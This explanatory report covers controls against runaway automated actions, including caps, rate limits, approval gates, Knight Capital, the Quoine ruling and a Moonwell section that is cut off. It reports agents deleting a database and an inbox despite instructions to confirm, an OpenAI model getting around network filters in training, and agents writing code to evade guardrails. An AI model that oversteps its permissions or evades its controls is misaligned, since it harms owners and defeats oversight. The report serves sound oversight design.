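# Runaway automated actions by AI agents: mass orders, mispriced sales and human approval

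## Why people cannot stop some automated actions in time

Companies have used software to place orders, set prices and move money for decades, and the software occasionally makes mistakes. A runaway action is an unintended automated action, or series of actions, that takes effect before a responsible person can stop it. In 2012, software with no AI model caused a 45-minute series of such actions at the trading firm Knight Capital.

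AI agents have since taken on the same kinds of work. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that can produce text and also use tools to take actions, such as ordering, paying or changing files. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition of an agent and that agents running on fixed rules are not new. Owners of AI agents have to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval and which a simple software limit can contain.

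### From an instruction to an effect

For example, the owner of an agent that restocks an office drinks fridge might tell it, in ordinary language, to keep the fridge full. The model receives that instruction along with the current stock figures and produces text. Part of the text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as an order for 24 cans from a particular supplier. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out with the owner's login and payment card. The supplier's computer books the order and returns a confirmation, which the model receives as more text, and the cycle begins again.

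An AI agent can carry out a task from the first step to the last without anyone reading its output. If a chatbot writes 2,400 instead of 24, the user sees a wrong answer on the screen and may well notice. An agent that makes the same mistake while placing an office's order has already bought 2,400 cans. A single call can do serious damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

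The software between the model and the tool can also enforce a hard limit, which is a bound that the model cannot change. Instructions in a prompt make violations rarer, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), but no mechanism prevents the action if the agent goes ahead anyway. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). She had tested the set-up on a dummy inbox, but her real one was so big that the agent lost the original instruction.

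*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an agent that can write and run code can in principle write code that gets around its guardrails. A hard spending limit is therefore safer if the bank or payment provider enforces it than if it is kept in a settings file on the machine where the agent works.

### The point of commitment

Most of what an agent does before a purchase, such as searching, comparing products and filling a cart, is easy to undo. The point of commitment is the step after which an action binds someone or cannot easily be undone, such as payment, shipment or deletion. In a purchase, this is usually the payment, but if the supplier allows free cancellation, it comes when the goods ship. In a sale, it comes when the seller accepts an order at a stated price, because the buyer then has a claim. In a transfer, it comes when the payment network accepts the instruction.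 A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer generally cannot be reversed.

IMDA similarly treats a change as hard to reverse when it triggers later obligations. Its example is entering into a contract or a sale.

A human check just before the point of commitment can still fail. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports a small case in which an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had never asked for. His agent had put four cartons of 18 in the online cart, though eggs were not on his shopping list. Smith then checked out the cart himself without catching the error.

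### Three kinds of failure

Some runaway actions are a single action repeated too often. The security firm Mandiant described an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to a paid online service in less than an hour. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Each call cost a little over $3 on average, so no single call would have looked alarming. A rate limit, which sets a hard cap on the number of actions in a given time, is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

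A rate limit does not stop a single action that is too large. The drive-through chatbot, for example, accepted 18,000 cups of water in one order. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing a later step to reorder far too much stock. The control for this kind of failure is a spending cap, a hard limit on the money an agent can commit per transaction or over a period. The per-transaction cap matters most here, and where the goods are cheap or free, a limit on quantity is also needed.

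The last kind of failure is a wrong price that others accept, as when a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for one dollar. A spending cap doesn't help, because the problem is too little money coming in. A price floor, which is a hard limit on how cheaply an item can be sold, does help. Unlike in the other failures, customers set the pace. The agent can quote one bad price and then do nothing, while customers who have spotted the mistake place the orders.

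Real incidents can combine the three. A wrong price that reaches a thousand buyers is also a repeated action, and an owner who has installed only one of the limits may not prevent the failure.

### How fast the loss grows

For a repeated action, a simple product gives the exposure:

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

The last term is itself a sum: the time to notice, plus the time to decide, plus the time to halt.

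Suppose an agent places two mistaken $40 orders a second, or 120 a minute. If someone notices after ten minutes and stops the agent at once, it has already placed 1,200 orders and spent $48,000. If that person needs five more minutes to find out whether the orders are real and who has the authority to shut the agent down, the total rises to $72,000. A $500 spending cap would stop the spending after twelve orders, which total $480 and take about six seconds, before anyone had noticed the problem.

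A rate limit lowers the number of orders per minute. At ten orders a minute, the same ten minutes cost $4,000. A price floor lowers the loss on each order. A stop control, often called a kill switch, halts a system already in operation, which shortens the time the error runs. A spending cap limits the total loss whatever the other three values are, so it is the most dependable of the four controls against a loss of money. But the cap resets. A daily cap of $500 on the same agent lets through $3,360 if nobody checks for a week.

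The formula is crude because it assumes a steady rate, an equal loss from each action and no recovery of losses. It does not work for a single oversized action, which is over before anyone can notice it. Even so, it fits the accounting agent reasonably well. The agent was making 15,000 calls an hour at about $3.30 each, and a limit of ten calls a minute would have held the hour's bill to roughly $2,000.

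It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to stop an automated action. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes an OpenAI model that got around network filters during training on 20 September 2026. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and engineers needed about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand.

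A budget or spending cap does not always work as a hard limit. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap woke up to an $18,000 bill. An attacker had found a forgotten public API key, the credential that lets software draw on a paid service, and sent 60,000 requests. The cause was theft rather than an agent's error, but a cap that allowed charges of nearly thirteen times its own amount would not have contained an agent's error either.

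Engineers know how to build limits on what agents can do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives every agent and every session separate budgets for tool calls, for changes in a given period and for spending. Such limits may be less common in practice. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with 35 developers of agent products, only three described timeouts for agents that overran their expected time or budget. Interviewees do not mention everything they do, so this is weak evidence that the others lacked timeouts.

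### Before, during and after

A person can stand in three places relative to an action.

An approval gate holds an action before it runs until a person, or another designated reviewer, accepts it. Among the security controls that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies, this is the only one that pauses the agent and hands the decision to a human. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a gateway that holds the tool call and shows the reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that call and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it. IMDA adds that the system should refuse the action by default when no reviewer can be reached.

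If a person must approve each order before it is placed, it no longer matters how long a runaway agent would otherwise go unnoticed, provided the reviewer catches the error. But approval causes delay. A reviewer who needs ten seconds per order can approve six a minute, and the agent in the example produces 120, so keeping up would take twenty reviewers. A single reviewer acts as an accidental rate limit, so even if that person approves everything, the agent spends $240 a minute instead of $4,800. People do approve requests too readily. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention when requests are many and mostly harmless, and automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposal without enough checking. IMDA suggests watching for both by tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how quickly they answer.

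Designers therefore try to reserve human approval for the actions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Under its scheme, software blocks the dangerous ones outright, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead has a middle tier in which the agent proceeds but notifies the user, who can undo the action. The guide puts sending an email in that tier, while IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions. Both would have a person approve payments, though IMDA also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval.

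In the second place, alongside the action, a person monitors the agent and can interrupt it. The person can watch directly or rely on what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely and halt it when a risk signal appears. The full formula applies here, with all three delays. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, expresses doubt that people can monitor well when agents act at superhuman speed and scale. It also says that kill switches and rollbacks may be useless once an action is irreversible. In the invented example, even if a very good monitor notices, decides and halts the agent within one minute, $4,800 is still lost, ten times what gets past the cap.

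The third place for human review is after the action. It cannot prevent a loss there, but it can correct a reversible one and stop a recurring one. IMDA describes the practice of Dayos, a business-software company. By the company's own figures, an agent closes about 60% of its internal IT tickets with no engineer involved, mostly things like password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Auditing afterwards seems sound for password resets but would be poor for payments, because it relies on being able to correct the mistake.

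### Failures that take days

In the exposure formula, a low rate does as much harm as a high one if nobody checks for long enough. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker took control of an API key belonging to the AI research organisation METR and used it for about three weeks, consuming model credits worth an estimated $600,000. That averages about $20 a minute. The runaway accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute but cost a twelfth as much in total. The METR case was also theft, but a faulty agent spending $20 a minute for as long would have run up the same bill.

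A faster kill switch would not have helped METR, because nobody had a reason to use it for three weeks. Someone has to check the account, or a cap has to take effect automatically.

### What publicised incidents can support

The seven cases and groups of cases below range from Knight Capital to the AI shopkeepers, shopping agents and coding agents of 2025 and 2026. They were chosen because each concerns money, goods or data that an automated system could commit, and because enough is public to establish what the system did, what losses resulted, what was only talked about, and which limit or approval was missing or failed. They can show how such failures happen, but not how often.

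No existing collection of incidents can show how common these failures are. Databases miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared 20 agent incidents from one repository with 16 from another and found only six in both. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. News-based databases also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so they probably over-represent fast failures relative to slow ones.

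Many incidents never become public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Readers can infer little about risk from that count without knowing how many runs produced it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate yields a large count.

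The most relevant collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events. Of the 92 that involved no attacker, 87 caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the registry's comparison of approval and full autonomy as strong evidence for human approval. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those with an approval step and 54% of those with full autonomy. But nearly all the approval-step records are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, which rarely harm anyone, and only two come from actual attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of record types, the shares were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy, and they consider even those figures based on too little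 evidence to draw conclusions from. Successful controls also seldom appear in public reports, so a $500 cap that stopped a faulty agent at its twelfth order would most likely leave no public record. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents.

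## Knight Capital, 2012: four million unintended trades in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty order-routing software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker and trading firm, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. The software followed rules that programmers had written and contained no AI model. Knight, which then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million.

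The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

The fault was in SMARS, a program that routed orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. It split each customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten child orders of 100 shares each. It had to stop sending child orders once it had bought all 1,000 shares.

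According to the SEC, the trouble began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could still run, but it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

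In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and one of them failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the code was missing from that server.

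When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Power Peg processed only 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, the router's child orders led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. (The SEC (2013) referred to more than 4 million orders when it announced the settlement, but in its formal order it counted 4 million executions and gave the number of orders only as "millions".) That is about 89,000 trades a minute. The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, so very few would have looked alarming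 individually. Together they cost about $10.2 million a minute.

### What Knight lost and what the exchange cancelled

By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it did not own those shares and would have to buy them later. Its trading also moved prices. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

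Knight had exited these positions by the next day, at a pre-tax loss that Knight Capital Group (2012) put at about $440 million. Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that the loss threatened the firm's stability. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that the figure later rose to $461.1 million, and that Knight took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight.

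The exchange reversed very little of the trading. It examined unusual trades in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and even in those it cancelled only trades beyond a set price, as Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* reported. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and shot up above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, so a purchase at a third above the previous day's price still stood. Six stocks are fewer than 4% of the 154 that Knight traded by mistake. For nearly all of the trades, then, execution was the point of commitment. (Courts have since had to decide whether mispriced trades should stand, in a dispute over the crypto platform Quoine.)

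### Why the people present did not stop it

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, customer orders for early trading caused an internal system to send automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff by the time the market opened. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

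Senior employees noticed the problem at the open, when they saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The time to notice in the exposure formula was therefore short, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and halting the system.

The monitoring tool made the decision harder. It showed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no alerts. It didn't display each account's limit, so the person watching had to know the limits by heart. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

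Knight had assigned that account a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The firm's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since software in one of its trading groups shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

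Knight also had no procedure for an incident like this, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight went back to the previous version of the software, which contained the fault. The attempt was understandable, since this is a common response to a bad update, but disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been much safer. Knight would have lost some business, because the router handled about 1% of US share trading, but an hour's lost business would almost certainly have cost less than the $10 million a minute it was losing.

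Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million at the market open. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm had not asked whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The rule that already required automatic checks

US law already required controls against this kind of failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the agency adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. Knight had been subject to it since July 2011, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight.

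The rule requires two kinds of automatic financial check before an order reaches the market. One blocks orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold, which must apply to the total across all of the broker's trading. The other rejects orders that appear to be mistakes, including apparent duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

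Some of these checks would not have stopped Knight's trades. A limit on the size of each order would have let them through, because they averaged 100 shares. Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. A capital threshold would have worked, because it adds the orders up. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares entering it would also have worked, and the SEC gives this as its example of a missing control. The comparison has to count shares rather than orders because a router normally sends out more orders than it receives.

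The broker must control these checks itself, with a narrow exception. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes 2014 SEC staff guidance that lets a broker hand over specific regulatory controls by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The exception does not cover the capital thresholds, so a customer can't raise the limit on its own trading.

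The rule also requires a broker to review its controls regularly and its chief executive to certify each year that they comply. At Knight, this human check failed. The compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed statements supporting the certification, and the chief executive signed it in March 2012. All nine believed that Knight complied, but the certificate omitted the statement of compliance because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice.

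### Stop controls and repeat limits in the EU

The EU's rules are more specific about stopping automated trading. The main text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must shut down automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

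RTS 6 also requires a stop control called "kill functionality", which must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), has clarified that this doesn't have to be a single button covering every system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second, which adds a limit that the trading firm doesn't control.

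Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight. Its orders were becoming trades at about 1,500 a second, cancellation could not undo those trades, and the router would have kept sending new orders. The limit on repeats suits this fault better because it turns the system off without anyone having to notice the problem.

In February 2026 ESMA explained how it expects supervisors to apply these rules, in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, but several of its points address weaknesses like Knight's:

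- Firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch a program stuck in a loop. Limits on individual child orders are not sufficient.
- A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit itself with its risk and compliance staff. If the trading desk can wave an order through, ESMA does not count the block as hard.
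- Two sets of people must monitor trading as it happens: the trader in charge and an independent risk function. ESMA does not think an IT department has the powers and tools to do the independent job, and at Knight the technology team was mostly left to handle the incident.
- Firms should test whether their systems can cope with twice their highest trading volume of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind just when staff needed it.

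ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is close to a limit. The trader can override them, ideally through a deliberate step such as retyping the order. This is a sensible way to reduce automation bias, but it only works if warnings are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

These rules have not prevented every failure. RTS 6 was already in force in 2022, when a flash crash, a sudden and brief collapse in share prices, hit Nordic markets. ESMA reviewed firms' controls in 2024 because of that crash. Most firms had built the required checks into their trading, but ESMA found that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

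### Where human approval would have helped

Under both the US and the EU rules, software checks each order, while people set the limits and have the authority to stop trading. Neither set of rules requires a person to approve every order. Some firms have traders authorise orders before they go out, but ESMA says this does not exempt them from the rules on algorithmic trading.

Knight's case mostly supports this division of work. At ten seconds per trade, it would have taken nearly 15,000 reviewers to keep up with the router. People could feasibly have reviewed the 212 parent orders, but this would not have helped, because those orders were correct. The error came later, when the router turned them into child orders.

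Requiring human approval of the software installation would probably have prevented the whole incident. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. A second technician would have had eight servers to check, several days before the market opened. It would have been much better to review the software change than the trades that resulted from it.

The case gives less support to relying on people to stop a system that is already running. Knight's staff were on site and saw the positions growing within moments of the opening, but they still needed about 45 minutes to stop the trading. Clear instructions to disconnect would have helped, but even if staff had stopped it in five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. It seems better for software to stop the trading and for a person to decide when to restart it, as with the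 EU's limit on repeats.

Because Knight did not have such controls, its case shows how much a firm can lose without them, but not how well they work.

### What carries over to AI agents

These limits apply to an order whatever produced it, and that is the most useful feature to copy. ESMA notes that some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce the signals that their trading systems act on, often with no human intervention. It tells them to consider the risks of those signals when they design their limits, but the orders still have to pass the same kinds of check. A spending cap on an AI agent can work the same way, applying to an order for 2,400 cans regardless of why the agent wants to buy them.

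The cap should also count money that the agent has committed but not yet paid. The SEC criticised Knight because its position limits ignored outstanding orders. A $500 cap would have the same flaw if it counted only completed card payments. If shops charge cards only when they ship, the agent could place thousands of dollars of orders before the first payment goes through.

Power Peg was dangerous because it still worked after nine years without use, and an AI agent's forgotten login or unused payment tool could be dangerous for the same reason. ESMA advises that a trading firm should be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent or help, and a business that rents an AI agent should want the same ability.

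Other parts of the securities rules are harder to copy for AI agents. A parent order specifies a number of shares, so software can detect when the router has bought too many. An instruction to keep the office fridge full contains no such number, so the owner has to supply one. Shares also have a market price throughout the trading day, which makes absurd orders fairly easy to spot. Most of what an agent might do, such as signing a contract or deleting a file, has no market price to check against. Limits on price and quantity also won't stop an agent from buying the wrong product at a normal price and in a normal quantity.

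A broker can also check all its orders at the one point they pass through on the way to the market. But an agent may have a payment card, an email account and the ability to run code, and a cap on card spending doesn't limit what it promises by email.

The biggest differences between Knight's trades and the actions of AI agents are in speed and reversibility, and both strengthen the case for human approval. Knight could sell its unwanted shares the next day, losing about 7% of the value of its positions, but someone whose agent has deleted the only copy of a database can't get it back. Many agents also act slowly enough for a person to keep up. Regulators had good reason not to require human approval for thousands of trades a second, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that makes five purchases a week.

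## Two crypto platforms that traded at the wrong price: Quoine and Moonwell

The exchange cancelled very few of Knight Capital's mistaken trades. When mistaken trades went through on the crypto exchange Quoine in April 2017, Quoine cancelled all of them the next day, and B2C2, the trading firm on the other side, sued and won. At Moonwell, a crypto lending service, a faulty price took effect in February 2026, and the project's approval rules then delayed the fix. No AI agent made the trades in either case, though an AI model helped write some of Moonwell's code.

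### How a password change led to trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran a platform where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It was also the platform's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer said it did about 98% of the market making, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which sets out the facts. A program called the Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's offers.

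On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The program could no longer collect outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message, because the notification was off. By the night of 19 April customers had used up nearly all the orders already on the platform.

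The shortage first affected Quoine's own lending software. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The platform continually estimated the cost of buying that ether back from the orders available at the time. With few normal offers left, the estimated cost rose sharply, and the platform flagged both customers as borrowers who might not be able to repay. It automatically closed their positions, without contacting them, by buying ether at the best price on offer, however high.

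The best price on offer came from B2C2's trading program. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price to keep it running in case there were ever too few orders. At that price it would sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The two programs made 13 trades at around midnight. The trades took 3,092.5 bitcoin from Pulsar and Tomita's accounts in exchange for 309.25 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and put the coins back.

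### The limits that were missing

Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform spent about 3,000 for it because there was no check that the account could cover the purchases. With such a check, Pulsar could have bought only about 1.35 ether at the fallback price, and would have lost less than half a percent of what the platform spent. The check is a simple spending cap, and it would have limited the loss even if nobody knew the price was wrong.

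A maximum purchase price, the buyer's equivalent of a price floor, would have prevented the trades. Even a limit of ten times the market rate would have rejected a price 250 times too high. But such a limit requires a market price for comparison, and Quoine's program for collecting outside prices had failed, so the limit would also have had to block forced purchases whenever the outside price was missing.

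Boonen, by contrast, had B2C2's program keep trading without data. That was reasonable for a market maker that wanted its program to run with little human help. He also considered the risk, and lowered the fallback price twice, first from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. An AI agent that restocks an office fridge has much less reason to keep going without data, so if it can't read the stock figures, it should order nothing and ask.

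### Why the contracts stood

In February 2020 four of the court's five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website in March 2017, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine could not add a term to the contract by uploading what looked like a summary of risks without telling anyone. They also thought the clause would not have helped Quoine, because it covered prices that the platform's system had got wrong, and B2C2's program had offered exactly the price that Boonen chose.

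Quoine's main defence was mistake. Courts do not usually release people from a contract because they misjudged it, but there is a narrow exception when the other side knows about the mistake. Singapore has two versions of it:

- Under the common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew.
- Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, the mistaken side may be able to escape if the other side merely ought to have known, provided that the other side also behaved unconscionably.

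The common-law version applies only to a mistake about the terms themselves. The judges illustrated this with *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats and said he had wanted old ones. A buyer who privately assumes the oats are old has to pay for them, even if the seller notices and keeps quiet. He can get out of the contract if the seller knew he thought it promised old oats. Pulsar had assumed it would never buy ether far from the market price. To the majority, this was an assumption about how the platform would behave, much like the buyer's private assumption.

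The judges also considered what B2C2 knew, in case they were wrong about the kind of mistake. This was difficult because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor, where B2C2 would have seen the error at once. The majority refused because both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

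B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at the programmer, who had decided what those outputs would be. The programmer's knowledge counts from the time of writing the program until the contract is formed. It still counts after the program is written because the programmer, or whoever is running the program, might learn of a mistake later and leave the program on to profit from it.

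So the question was whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something very unusual happened. His email the next morning did not count against him, because it showed only what he knew after the trades.

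The judgment does not show how much the trades cost Quoine, because the courts had left damages for later. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, which had risen greatly in price since the trades. B2C2 also lost a claim that Quoine had held the coins on trust for it.

### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular error or believe that nobody could ever accept the price for any other reason. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and the state of the market, which Boonen had already answered in his email. Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that people who use them accept every obvious malfunction.

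He agreed that Quoine had been careless but did not think this justified a windfall for B2C2 of perhaps millions of dollars. If someone had cut the Quoter's cable with a digger, the same trades could have followed without any carelessness at Quoine.

Mance's result is probably closer to what most people consider fair, but the majority's rule has practical advantages. Traders know immediately whether a trade is binding, and the business best placed to prevent the failure has a strong reason to install limits. Mance's rule works only if someone acts quickly, because he would have protected any outsider who had innocently bought the coins in the meantime. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal, but someone could make that argument in another case.

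The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends so heavily on the program being deterministic. Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin, but the owner of an AI agent may never choose a price, and the person who trained the model certainly didn't choose the price the agent used. The trial judge expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The point about later knowledge is easier to apply. Someone who discovers that their agent is profiting from another person's error, and leaves it running, would be in a weaker position than B2C2.

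### The UN's model law on automated contracts

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template for national legislation, so it has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, including AI agents.

Its starting point is close to the majority's. A contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. Unless the two sides have agreed on another method, an automated action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, who cannot disown it just because the outcome was unexpected.

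An optional provision, Article 8, makes an exception to this rule. The other side cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Unlike Singapore's equitable rule, Article 8 does not require unconscionable behaviour.

Quoine's case would have been much closer under Article 8. Pulsar could hardly have expected its account to pay 250 times the market rate, but it is harder to decide what B2C2 should have known. A court might still have let B2C2 keep the bitcoin if it considered the time of the trades, when nobody at B2C2 was watching. It probably would not have done so if it considered the time when B2C2 tried to rely on the trades, after Boonen's email. UNCITRAL discussed adding a rule on how to judge the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but decided to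 leave this to the courts.

The parties can also override Article 8 by agreement, so Quoine's promise that filled orders were irreversible might have defeated it anyway. UNCITRAL encourages businesses to agree in advance on what happens when a system does something unexpected, and it deliberately left room for trading platforms' own rules on reversing erroneous trades. The most useful lesson for a platform is probably to set such rules in advance. Quoine would have had a much better case with a published rule that it would cancel any trade beyond a set distance from the market price, like the threshold the New York exchange set after Knight's trades.

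*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May 2026 version. It adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

### How Moonwell priced a $2,200 token at $1.12

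Moonwell lends cryptocurrency through smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take a corresponding amount of the collateral, usually with a small bonus. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it. The smart contracts get each token's value from a price feed called an oracle.

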